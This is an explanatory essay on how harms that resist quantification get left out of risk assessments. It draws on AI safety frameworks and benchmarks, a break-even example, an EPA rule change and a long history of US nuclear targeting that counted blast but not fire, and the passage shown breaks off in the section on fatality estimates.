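# Harms left out of AI risk assessments because they are hard to quantify

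## How a harm drops out of a risk assessment

A risk assessment is a procedure for deciding whether a danger is acceptable. Assessors list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each outcome is and how much damage it would do, compare the result with a limit, and decide what to do. Engineers and regulators have used this procedure for decades, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now follow a version of it before they release a new model.

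A harm is hard to quantify when nobody can estimate its likelihood or size with the methods the organization accepts. Such harms tend not to affect the decision, even when everyone involved knows about them. For example, US nuclear planners calculated blast damage for decades but left out fire damage. From here on, "omission" means leaving a harm out of the calculation or test that determines the decision, even if the document discusses the harm elsewhere.

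### Four steps, four places to vanish

Much of the problem comes from how analysts calculate total risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed treating risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Analysts often reduce the set to a single figure, the expected loss. The formula in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, is probability times consequence, so a 2% yearly chance of a $50 million data breach comes to $1 million a year. For several scenarios, the analyst adds up the products. A scenario without a numerical probability or consequence has no product to add, and leaving it out gives the same total as entering zero, even if nobody believes the harm is zero.

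ISO's standard *Risk management* (2018) divides assessment into identification, analysis (estimating the risk) and evaluation (comparing the estimate with a limit). Treatment, or deciding what to do about the risk, comes next. A harm can drop out at any of these four steps.

A definition can exclude a harm at the identification step, before anyone judges how large it is. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation (such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, pointed out that this definition leaves out damage that several models, each below the limit, could do together. It also leaves out harms where AI is one contributing cause among many, as when misinformation slowly wears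 down trust in democratic institutions.

At the estimation step, assessors may describe a harm with an adjective instead of a number. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, noted that qualitative assessments generally produce results such as "small", which cannot be added to a figure like $6 million. Even if assessors do estimate the harm, there may be no threshold to compare it with. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that setting thresholds is especially hard for risks with wide effects on society. At the last step, decision-makers may read about the harm but still base their choice on the table's total, which omits it.

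### How AI companies test for danger

AI companies face the extra difficulty of having no past cases to count, because the disasters they worry about most have not happened. Instead, they run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and treat the results as an indirect sign of the harm it could cause. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model to find its weaknesses.

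A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. The limit is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires the company to have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. The dangers cited most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

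This design works well for harms that depend on one identifiable skill of one model, but much less well for harms that build up over millions of ordinary conversations. In those cases there may be no skill to test and no moment at which the model crosses a threshold. OpenAI also tracks a risk only if it can be measured.

A test score is also only a proxy for the harm of interest, and can differ greatly from it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 of them the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, and only 36 distinguished levels of severity. So even when tests cover a harm, they often don't measure how severe it is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues also note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve actual harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the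 risks are low, since red teams with little time or access often miss faults.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a city wants AI to handle claims for a housing benefit, and its staff compare two plans. Under the automatic plan, the AI decides every claim alone. Under the review plan, a caseworker checks each refusal before it goes out. The staff can estimate the yearly losses from wrong payments, data breaches and late payments, and the review plan does worse on all three, partly because more people handle the files. Some people who qualify will also be refused and give up. The city keeps no record of people who give up, so the staff enter zero for that harm.

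| Invented yearly losses, $ million | Automatic plan | Review plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Data breaches | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Late payments | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| People who give up, entered as zero | 0 | 0 |
| **Total with the zero** | **6.0** | **8.0** |
| People who give up, as a range | 3 to 30 | 0.3 to 3 |
| **Total with the range** | **9 to 36** | **8.3 to 11** |

If the harm from wrong refusals is counted as zero, the automatic plan comes out $2 million ahead. Suppose someone's rough guess is that this harm would be $3 million to $30 million under the automatic plan, a range so wide that an assessor might hesitate to put it in a table. Suppose also that caseworkers under the review plan would catch nine in ten of the wrong refusals, however many there were. The review plan is then better across the whole range.

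The staff only needed to know whether the loss exceeded about $2.2 million, the point where the two plans tie. Sunstein (2024), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends this method, called break-even analysis, to government agencies that cannot put a number on a benefit. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts one of his examples, in which a project brings $60 million in benefits, costs $55 million and kills a thousand sea otters. The loss of the otters outweighs the project's net benefit if each otter is worth more than $5,000, and people can debate that without knowing an otter's exact value. In the housing case, if a lost benefit is worth $2,000 a year, the loss passes the break-even point if more than about 1,100 people would give up, and caseworkers could probably judge whether that many would.

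A wide range does not always reverse the ranking. If the guess had started at $1 million, the automatic plan would still win at the low end, with a total of $7.0 million against $8.1 million. The result also depends on the assumption that caseworkers catch nine in ten wrong refusals. If they caught only half, the point at which the plans tie would rise to $4 million, which is inside the range. In both cases the staff would at least know which fact to find out, which they could not see when the harm was entered as zero.

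Assessors can avoid counting a harm as zero without inventing a price for it. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, has assessors record harms to dignity or autonomy by category, never add them up, and mark an absence of signal as "Unresolved, not safe". *R-BED* acknowledges that such entries limit any overall total.

### Five reasons for an omission

A harm can be left blank in the table for different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies. Five reasons account for most cases.

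Sometimes an assessment omits a harm because no method exists to quantify it. The evidence for this explanation is a record of failed attempts inside and outside the organization. The explanation is wrong if an outsider produced a usable estimate with the information available at the time.

Sometimes an organization leaves out a harm because it distrusts the available method for estimating it. If that is the real reason, the organization should have written down its technical objections and what would make the method acceptable, and ideally spent money on improving it. The best check is whether it also distrusts rough estimates whose results it likes.

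A harm can also drop out because it falls outside every unit's remit, in which case the files contain no argument for excluding it. AI is prone to this because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, as Bengio and colleagues observe. Their own report is a more defensible example. The 2026 edition no longer addresses bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition did, and it is meant to complement other assessments of broader concerns, including one by a United Nations panel. Whether that counts as an omission depends on whether someone else actually assesses those harms.

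If an organization left out a harm because it judged the harm too small, someone must have had at least a rough figure or an upper bound, and that figure should date from before the decision. If the organization also says the harm was impossible to measure, it needs to explain how it judged the size.

Finally, a harm may be left out because counting it is inconvenient. The signs are that a number disappears when it starts to threaten a plan, that only unwelcome figures are held to strict standards, and that managers shelved estimates their staff had made. Missing records don't rule this out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents may turn up in a lawsuit.

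Distrust and inconvenience are the hardest reasons to tell apart, as a recent case outside AI shows. On January 12, 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released its analysis of a rule on power-plant turbines and stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). The 2024 proposal for the rule had put those benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The EPA's stated reason was distrust of its older figures, which it said gave "a false sense of precision" and, as Newsday reported, came without ranges. A spokesperson answered critics that not monetizing a harm is different from not considering it, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), and the agency promised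 to resume monetizing the benefits once its models meet "rigorous" standards.

The EPA still counts emissions, but the Salata Institute at Harvard objects that emissions alone reveal almost nothing about health until someone links them to what people breathe and how their bodies respond. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* adds that the agency was attacking peer-reviewed approaches it had used for decades. The obvious way to fix a missing range is to add one, but the EPA left the value blank. This suggests that the EPA dropped the figure because it was inconvenient, but doesn't prove it. Stronger evidence would be whether the agency now holds its estimates of what rules cost industry to the same standard.

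### Does the evidence favor what is easy to measure?

Casper and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond any single organization. Most effects of AI on society are hard to predict in a laboratory, so researchers learn more about the effects that are easy to study. Policymakers who wait for evidence will then neglect the other effects only because they are harder to study.

The paper's main example is social bias in language models. Explicit bias is easy to spot, and developers can fairly easily train a model to stop making harmful statements about a group. The trained models still show subtler bias in the words and associations they use for different people, but they would pass a test that checks only for explicit statements. Benchmarks have a similar weakness. The paper cites a review that found many tests meant to assess harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability.

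The argument gives good reason to think that leaving out a harm makes an assessment understate the risk, but little basis for estimating by how much. A blank shouldn't be read as "small", though the missing harm might still be small. In the bias example, researchers did eventually find ways to detect the subtle kind, which suggests that harms are sometimes called hard to measure only because nobody has tried very hard yet.

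False precision is one serious reason to leave weak numbers out. In the housing example, the guess about people who give up outweighs every other row, so whoever picks its range more or less picks the plan. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote as opponents, make a similar objection to estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI, which they say aren't meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. This is a good argument against publishing $14.2 million as if someone had measured it, but it gives little support for using zero, which has no data behind it either. Break-even analysis avoids most of the difficulty by leaving the weak number out of the sum while still considering the harm in the decision.

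Another worry is that rules based on a mistaken fear can be useless or harmful. Some of the researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticize ask for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy. The two sides are closer than they sound, because Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with their systems. They don't accept it as a reason to postpone rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and publish risk assessments. Those rules produce the missing evidence, and if the feared harm turns out to be small, the burden will have been some paperwork.

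The remaining concern, that tracking more harms dilutes attention, has no easy answer. Testing takes skilled people and time before a release, and a company that tracks forty harms badly may protect the public less than one that tracks three well. Someone has to shorten the list. Casper and colleagues give good reasons not to choose harms by how easy they are to measure, but they don't offer another rule for ranking them.

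## Nuclear planners count blast and leave out fire, 1945 to 1961

For more than half a century, the US military calculated how many nuclear weapons a target needed from blast damage alone and ignored fire damage. The planners knew that nuclear weapons start fires. In 1945, Hiroshima burned in a firestorm, in which many ignitions over a large area merge and burn at once. American bombers had burned Tokyo with incendiary bombs a few months earlier. Lynn Eden concluded in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), a history based on declassified documents and interviews, that because of this omission the government built far more warheads than its own war plans required.

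### Why blast was easier to calculate

A nuclear explosion sends out a wave of compressed air. Engineers describe its strength by the overpressure, the pressure above the normal 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi) at sea level. The wave brings a brief, violent wind, whose push is called dynamic pressure. Large buildings mostly fail under the overpressure, while the wind knocks down trees and utility poles, according to *A Nuclear Weapon Over Detroit or Leningrad*, a tutorial from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. A few psi can do great damage because the pressure acts on every square inch of a surface. A one-megaton explosion is equal to a million tons of TNT. Four miles from an explosion of that size in the air, the overpressure is above 5 psi, which puts more than 180 tons of force on the wall of a typical two-story house.

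Blast also follows a simple scaling rule. The distance at which a given overpressure occurs grows with the cube root of the weapon's yield, or explosive energy, as long as the height of the explosion grows in proportion. Planners can therefore use one set of curves, drawn for a one-kiloton explosion, for much larger weapons. The government handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of finding the overpressure 1,860 feet from the point directly below a 100-kiloton weapon that explodes at 2,320 feet. The cube root of 100 is about 4.64, and dividing the height and the distance by that number gives 500 and 400 feet. The one-kiloton curve shows 50 psi there, so the larger weapon also produces 50 psi at 1,860 feet.

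Fire damage takes more steps to predict than blast damage. The flash from the fireball ignites paper, curtains and furniture in its direct line of sight. The blast wave then breaks gas lines, furnaces and electrical circuits, which starts more fires, but it may also blow some out. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* calls studies of that last effect very contradictory. If enough fires merge, the heated air above them rises, cooler air rushes in from all sides, and this wind drives the flames along the streets. According to Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, analysts concluded soon after the war that the outcome depended on too many variables, such as the weather, to predict.

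So the planners had a technical reason to treat the two effects differently, though some physicists later argued that they had looked at fire on too small a scale. Fire can reach places where blast does little damage. An article by Steven Starr, Eden and the physicist Theodore Postol, reposted by World Beyond War, describes an 800-kiloton explosion over Manhattan. At 5.35 miles, the blast would do little structural damage to heavy buildings, so a planner using a blast table would count them as standing. But the flash there would deliver twice as much heat as reached the edge of the Hiroshima mass fire.

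### From a target's number to a probability

By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence analysts had built the Vulnerability Number (VN) system, a method for predicting blast damage. Two unclassified manuals show how it worked in the 1970s. Culler wrote *Hand Calculator Programs for Weapons Effects Analyses* (1976) for colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory. Kephart wrote *Damage Probability Computer for Point Targets with P and Q Vulnerability Numbers* (1977) for RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force.

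A planner starts with the target's rating, which is 25P6 in Culler's example. The 25 expresses hardness, and each additional point means the target withstands 20% more pressure. The P means overpressure destroys the target (targets that fail mainly from wind get a Q). The 6, called the K factor, indicates how much the target's response depends on the size of the weapon.

The planner then adjusts the rating for yield. The blast wave from a larger weapon lasts longer, so a lower pressure can do the same damage. Culler's target has an even chance of suffering the specified damage at 74 psi from a 100-kiloton weapon and at 55 psi from a one-megaton weapon. For a much harder target, rated 36P6, Kephart gives 990 psi for a 10-kiloton weapon and 410 psi for a one-megaton weapon.

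Buildings of the same type differ in strength, so the share that fails rises gradually with blast pressure. If half the targets in a class fail at 75 psi, the system predicts that 73% will fail at 90 psi and 99% at 150 psi.

Next the planner converts the pressure into a distance, the weapon radius. For the 25P6 target and a 100-kiloton explosion at ground level, it is 1,769 feet. The remaining input is accuracy, expressed as the circular error probable, the distance from the aim point within which half the weapons land. Culler's calculator program amounts to one formula, in which R is the weapon radius and C the circular error probable:

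P = 1 − exp[ −R² / (1.44 C² + 0.08 R²) ]

The 0.08 term allows for damage tapering off with distance instead of stopping at a sharp edge. The probability of destroying the target is 0.84 if half the weapons land within 1,000 feet, but falls to 0.59 if half land within 1,500 feet.

If this probability is lower than their orders require, planners add weapons until it is high enough. *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces*, an independent reconstruction by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives one Minuteman III warhead a 0.39 chance of severely damaging a Soviet SS-17 missile silo, two warheads a 0.63 chance, and three a 0.77 chance.

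Planners couldn't include fire at any of these steps, because a target's letter refers to a kind of air pressure and the weapon radius is the distance at which the blast produces a given pressure. In risk assessment terms, they had identified the harm from fire and then dropped it at the estimation step.

The precise output also hid a good deal of uncertainty about blast. Kephart warned users that results "could be grossly in error" because the calculator ignored uncertainty about yield, accuracy, height of burst, target location and target strength. He listed cratering, ground shock and fallout among the effects it left out, but did not mention fire. Culler told readers to use his programs as tools, not oracles. Planners accepted these large uncertainties about blast, for which they had a formula, but excluded fire on the ground that it was uncertain.

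### Fire over Washington

Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon, about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, put the overpressure on the building at about 140 psi, enough to bring it close to collapse. At Pentagon City, a shopping and office complex seven-tenths of a mile away, the overpressure would be 36 psi, and the flash would melt asphalt and set fire to the interiors of buildings and cars. Eden estimates that within tens of minutes a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles and kill everyone in it. The San Francisco fire of 1906 burned less than 5 square miles (12 square kilometers) in three days, according to *Physical Effects and Environmental Consequences*. The Hamburg firestorm of July 1943 burned a little over 5 square miles in six hours.

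Published accounts disagree about how far from the Pentagon the fire would reach. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), an edited collection of declassified documents, gives an outer limit of 6.4 miles. *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns* (Lefkowitz) quotes Eden's own article, which gives a range of 3.5 to 4.6 miles. The 6.4 is almost certainly 4.6 with its digits swapped, because radii of 3.5 and 4.6 miles give about 38 and 66 square miles, which fits Eden's areas, while a radius of 6.4 miles gives about 129. *Whole World on Fire* (Atomic Archive, 2005), a review of Eden's book, quotes a slightly narrower range of 45 to 60 square miles.

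The height of the explosion affects the comparison between blast and fire. Zimmerman (2005), in *Whole World on Fire*, a critical review, objected that planners would normally choose a higher burst, which spreads blast damage over a wider area. Zimmerman had misread the example as a 100-kiloton explosion at ground level, but the general point holds. Brode answered that a low burst is reasonable against the Pentagon, which has several floors underground, but accepted that a higher one might damage ordinary city buildings over a larger area. The example therefore fairly represents an attack on the Pentagon but is a less reliable guide to the ratio of fire damage to blast damage in an attack on a city.

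### What a larger radius does to the number of weapons

Doubling the radius of destruction quadruples the area destroyed. Suppose a weapon destroys buildings by blast out to 2 miles, an area of 12.6 square miles. A planner who wants to destroy 100 square miles of city needs about eight such weapons, ignoring gaps and overlaps. If fire extends the destruction to 4 miles, each weapon covers 50 square miles and two are enough. A planner who counts only blast could also reach 4 miles with a bigger weapon, but under the cube-root rule it would need eight times the yield.

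Burr quotes Eden's "very conservative estimate" that mass fires double the damage. Doubling the damaged area takes only a 41% increase in radius, and it halves the number of weapons needed to cover a given target area. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's weapons-effects research office, estimated that fire radii were two to five times blast radii, which would mean 4 to 25 times the area.

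The saving is different for a single building. The table uses Culler's target with the poorer accuracy of 1,500 feet, and assumes that the target can burn, that fire doubles the weapon radius, and that one miss doesn't make another more likely.

| Weapons aimed at the target | Chance of destruction, blast only | Chance with the radius doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 95% |
| 2 | 83% | over 99% |
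| 3 | 93% | over 99% |
| 4 | 97% | over 99% |

The first comprehensive US nuclear war plan, drawn up in 1960, required 95% assurance of destroying targets that directly threatened the continental United States, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). A planner who counted only blast would need four weapons to meet that standard here. With the doubled radius, one weapon gives about 94.8% assurance, just short of the standard, and two exceed it.

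This arithmetic applies only to targets that burn. Fire would do little to a buried missile silo or a concrete runway, and the war plan included many military targets. The factor of four from the city example therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of the arsenal was unnecessary. Counting fire would have meant fewer weapons mainly for cities, factories and bases with ordinary buildings.

### How the blast frame formed

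Eden explains the omission through what she calls an organizational frame, an organization's settled way of defining its problems and what counts as a solution. *Response to My Critics* (Eden 2006) traces the idea to Wiebe Bijker, a scholar of technology who used it for communities of engineers and scientists. Eden starts instead with the organization, whose history and goals determine which experts it recruits. Those experts build routines for the problems they know how to solve. The routines then make some questions easy to answer and leave no one responsible for others.

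The Air Force's way of thinking about bomb damage came from precision bombing. Before World War II, American air planners had settled on a strategy of destroying particular targets, such as a factory, so they wanted to know how much force would wreck a given structure. That question drew attention to blast and away from fires that burn whole districts, even though the United States went on to burn whole districts of Japanese cities.

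After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey sent teams to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Brode reread their reports and found several places where the surveyors were annoyed that fire damage made it harder to assess blast damage to buildings. He inferred that they had been told to measure blast. They still recorded the fire damage in detail, and Brode considered their records consistent with modern fire predictions. So by the late 1940s the government had much of the data needed to study atomic fires.

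The earliest schemes for predicting atomic bomb damage date from 1947 and 1948, according to *City on fire* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2004). Civil engineers who knew how structures respond to sudden loads played an important part in the early targeting methods. Brode agreed with Eden that no comparable experts on fire took part. Brode had spent the first few decades of his career refining blast predictions, and thought the same effort on fire might have changed how planners first chose targets for atomic bombs.

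Each weapons test made blast more predictable but left fire about as uncertain as before. On March 17, 1953, at the Nevada Test Site, a nuclear explosion called Shot Annie destroyed a wooden house, and the photographs of its destruction became famous. The testers had made House No. 1 highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast without a fire interfering. This was sensible for a single experiment, since it is hard to tell from a burned house which wall failed first. But according to Burr, the planners who used such tests to improve the VN system had no interest in predicting firestorms.

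By the end of the 1950s, the belief that planners could predict blast but not fire was partly a result of the research they had funded. *Book Review on Fire* (Eden, 2005), a letter to *Physics Today*, rejects the idea that either a conspiracy or organizational interests explain the omission of fire, a conclusion that some reviewers dispute. Brode also doubted there had been a conspiracy, and thought he had been too close to the process to have missed one.

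The frame affected what people could ask as well as what they calculated. In 1988, someone told Eden about a military briefing they had attended on the war plan. An officer was presenting the percentage of each type of target that would be destroyed when an audience member asked how many people the plan would kill. The officer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and carried on.

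### Early estimates that included fire

People outside the targeting staff did think about fire. The physicist Hans Bethe pointed out in *Scientific American* in 1950 that very large weapons would be useful mainly for starting fires. In July 1952, Bernard Brodie, Charles Hitch and Ernst Plesset of RAND finished a study of the hydrogen bombs then under development. They concluded that if a five-megaton bomb hit a city, a firestorm "must be expected as far out" as four miles. They briefed officials throughout the national security establishment, including President Truman.

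RAND's estimate gave a yield and a radius, which was enough for a rough calculation, so it weakens the claim that fire could not be estimated. But it had no ratings for different buildings and no probabilities, so it was far from a complete method. It may also have been far too low, since Eden gives about the same fire radius for a weapon with only 6% of the yield. A planner in 1952 could reasonably have distrusted the exact figure, but that was a reason to use a range. Even a low estimate of the fire radius would have shown whether fire could change the number of weapons needed. Break-even analysis uses the same kind of test for a harm with no agreed value. RAND went back to emphasizing blast in most of its work.

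The same emphasis reached the State Department. In March 1957, Christian Herter, the new under secretary of state, received a briefing on weapons effects that described blast as the "primary destruction agent" for buildings. The briefing outline gave the energies needed to ignite wood and paper, but it treated fire as less important than blast and listed taking cover as protection against heat. But in a mass fire, people sheltering in basements could die from heat or carbon monoxide.

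A letter from February 1957 is the best evidence that technical difficulty was not the only reason planners left out fire. John Morse, a Navy captain who had directed atomic planning for the US European Command, wrote to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission about a Pentagon study of "bonus" effects, the damage that planners left out of their calculations. The study had found that smaller weapons could be enough if planners counted the total effect of an explosion. Morse wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy.

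If Morse was right, somebody got rid of an unwelcome estimate, which is one sign that a harm was inconvenient to count. But fallout is the only neglected effect he mentions in his letter, and the study is gone. The letter shows that some officials resisted counting side effects in general, but not that they had an estimate of fire damage and suppressed it.

### The objections of 1960 and 1961

In 1960, President Eisenhower approved a Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff to combine the nuclear plans of the Air Force and the Navy. The head of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear strike force, also directed the staff. Within months, the staff produced the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), which called for a massive attack on military, government and urban-industrial targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. The force on alert alone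 carried more than 1,700 nuclear weapons, and the plan assigned two or more to some aim points.

George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who was Eisenhower's science adviser, attended briefings by the planning staff from November 3 to 5. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* described the new plan as "a refinement, a combination and expansion" of earlier Strategic Air Command plans in its choice of targets and required damage. The new joint organization had inherited the blast-only method along with the old plans. On November 25, Kistiakowsky told the president that the staff had measured damage only by blast and neglected heat, the resulting fires, and fallout. He thought the damage standards led to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". Eisenhower told an aide that the briefing had "frightened the devil out of me".

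Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, had come to a similar view. On November 23, his military assistant wrote to the head of the Strategic Air Command that counting only blast had "perhaps increased unrealistically" the number of weapons required. The assistant added that nobody had tried to account for heat or even radiation in target planning. Eden made the same argument four decades later.

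Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, made the most definite prediction. "It is certain that there will be many firestorms," he wrote to the Navy's senior officers on December 4. He also complained about SIOP-62's damage standard, under which Hiroshima facilities that could no longer operate and were never repaired would not have counted as sufficiently damaged. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004), a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki, which one bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated, would receive three 80-kiloton weapons under the plan, with about 12 times the explosive energy. Leaving out fire accounts for only part of the excess, since the planners also set very high damage standards and demanded great certainty of meeting them.

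The Navy had its own reasons to object to the plan. George Rathjens, who worked for Kistiakowsky, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (1986) that the Navy had prompted the science adviser's trip. As he understood it, Navy leaders feared that the plan would strengthen the Air Force in its competition with the Navy. Burke had also opposed putting the Strategic Air Command in charge of joint planning, so a finding that the plan used too many weapons suited him. His motive is a reason to check his claim about fire, but others supported it, including Kistiakowsky, a scientist from outside both services. The burning of Hiroshima was also evidence for it.

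The planning staff answered in June 1961 with a study of its damage criteria. It began with the VN system and discussed fire only briefly. The analysts noted that the spread of fire depends on several conditions, reviewed the damage in Japan, and concluded that firestorms are "not a special characteristic of nuclear explosions" and "may or may not occur". The government has blacked out much of the released copy, so the staff may have made a fuller technical case than the public can read.

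The staff's main evidence was Nagasaki, where they believed the bomb had caused no firestorm. Eden, citing Postol, argues that it did cause one. Nagasaki lies in a valley that slopes upward, and in her account the sides acted like the walls of a fireplace and the slope like its flue, drawing the fire uphill. But even if the staff were right about Nagasaki, their conclusion doesn't follow, because one of the two atomic attacks on cities had still produced a firestorm. That is a poor basis for a precise probability, and an even poorer one for a probability of zero. The weapons in SIOP-62 were also far more powerful than either bomb.

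Everything the VN system predicts also "may or may not occur." When a weapon had a 59% chance of destroying its target, planners accounted for the uncertainty by multiplying probabilities. They didn't have a curve they trusted for fire, and the 1961 study, as released, doesn't describe any attempt to develop one or the evidence that would have changed the staff's mind.

The planners' best defense is that a commander who must be sure of destroying a bomber base has good reason not to rely on a fire that might fail to spread. Counting fire damage as zero is safe for that purpose, but it is reckless in an estimate of civilian deaths, and it always raises the number of weapons that a plan seems to need. SIOP-62 used one calculation for all of these purposes, so it concealed part of the damage the attack would do.

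Gates sent his concerns to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on January 20, 1961, the day the Eisenhower administration left office. The war plan took effect that April. According to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007), the plan appalled Robert McNamara, the next secretary of defense, but the first version revised under him remained massively destructive. No one seriously challenged the planning staff's blast-only method again until the early 1980s.

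## The attempt to add fire to nuclear damage estimates, and why it failed

The official view of nuclear fires barely changed between 1961, when target planners wrote that firestorms "may or may not occur", and 1979, when Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published *The Effects of Nuclear War* (reproduced by Atomic Archive). The study estimated that about 10% of buildings would have a serious fire where the overpressure reached 5 psi, and about 2% where it reached 2 psi. These fires might merge into a mass fire, but according to the study, intense research had still provided "no basis for estimating its probability". For an attack on a single city, the study estimated 220,000 to 2.5 million deaths and called the extent of fire damage a further uncertainty.

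Some experts doubted that American or Soviet cities could have a firestorm at all, because they thought one needed at least 8 pounds of burnable material per square foot. Hamburg had 32, but a typical US suburb had 2, and a neighborhood of two-story brick row houses had 5. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that Congress requested, traces the 8-pound threshold to Rodden and colleagues, who in 1965 estimated that Hiroshima had 39 kilograms of fuel per square meter, or 8 pounds per square foot. That estimate became the minimum for a firestorm. But the amount of fuel in one city that burned can't show that a city with less fuel wouldn't burn the same way, especially under a weapon many times as powerful.

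### Brode and Small's argument

Harold Brode, a physicist who had spent the first decades of his career on blast, took up fire in the late 1970s at Pacific-Sierra Research, a California company. Much of the fire research the government had paid for before then was for civil defense. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of papers the two exchanged or collected, lists a civil defense manual on fire from bombing that first appeared in 1950, and regular meetings of civil defense fire researchers in the 1960s and 1970s. Many of the papers at those meetings dealt with how fire spreads through a city and what fire departments could do about it. The catalogue also lists an undated memorandum on urban fire spread from the Air Force's Physical Vulnerability Division, which specialized in predicting blast damage. The Air Force had therefore at least looked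 at fire spread, which is the hardest part of fire to predict.

How fire spreads depends on the wind, the gaps between buildings and the firefighters. Brode and his colleague Richard Small argued that these factors would matter much less after a nuclear explosion because so many fires would start at once. In *Fire Damage and Strategic Targeting*, which they finished for the Defense Nuclear Agency in June 1983, they wrote that a detonation "ensures a very large number of ignitions" and the rapid development of a large fire. According to excerpts published by Burr, they concluded that fire predictions could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions", despite uncertainty about weather and civil defense.

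The 1979 estimates illustrate the reasoning. If each of the 20 buildings on a block has a 10% chance of a serious fire, and the fires start independently, the chance that at least one building burns is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Nobody can say which building it will be, but the total across many blocks is far more predictable. In a district of 400 such blocks, the share with a fire will almost certainly lie between 83% and 93%, and each fire then has to cross only one block.

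The averaging works only for chance differences between buildings. Fog between the fireball and the city weakens the flash everywhere, and a dry summer makes everything easier to light, so errors from weather don't cancel out, however many buildings there are. Weather therefore remains a problem for Brode and Small's argument, although planners could have handled it as they handled uncertain missile accuracy, by calculating the result for several cases and taking a weighted average.

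The standard "as reliable as blast" was also lower than it sounds. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2015) describes air blast as perhaps the best understood of all nuclear effects, but notes that most of the formulas for it assume flat, perfectly smooth ground. Hills, buildings and heated layers of dusty air can change the blast considerably, and the prediction tools mostly ignore them.

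Wartime bombing offers some evidence that simultaneous ignition matters. Postol (1986), in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, compared the incendiary raid on Tokyo in March 1945 with the atomic attack on Hiroshima. The Tokyo fire killed about 84,000 people over nearly 16 square miles. Hiroshima lost 70,000 to 80,000 over 4.4 square miles, about three times as many per square mile, although the burned part of Tokyo was more heavily populated. Postol attributes the difference to the Tokyo fire developing more slowly and leaving the streets mostly open, so that many people escaped. Blast and radiation also killed people in Hiroshima, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fire. But a firestorm also followed at Hamburg, where two out of three buildings in a 4.5-square-mile area were on fire within about 20 minutes.

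### Postol's estimate of the dead

The official method for predicting deaths applied Hiroshima's death rate at each level of overpressure to the places where a bigger weapon would produce the same overpressure. In Hiroshima, about 30% of people died where the overpressure was 5 psi, nearly a mile from the point below the explosion. A one-megaton weapon produces 5 psi at about 4 miles, so analysts assumed that 30% would die there too. Hiroshima's death rates included people killed by fire, so analysts were also assuming that danger from fire grows with the size of a weapon exactly as danger from blast does.

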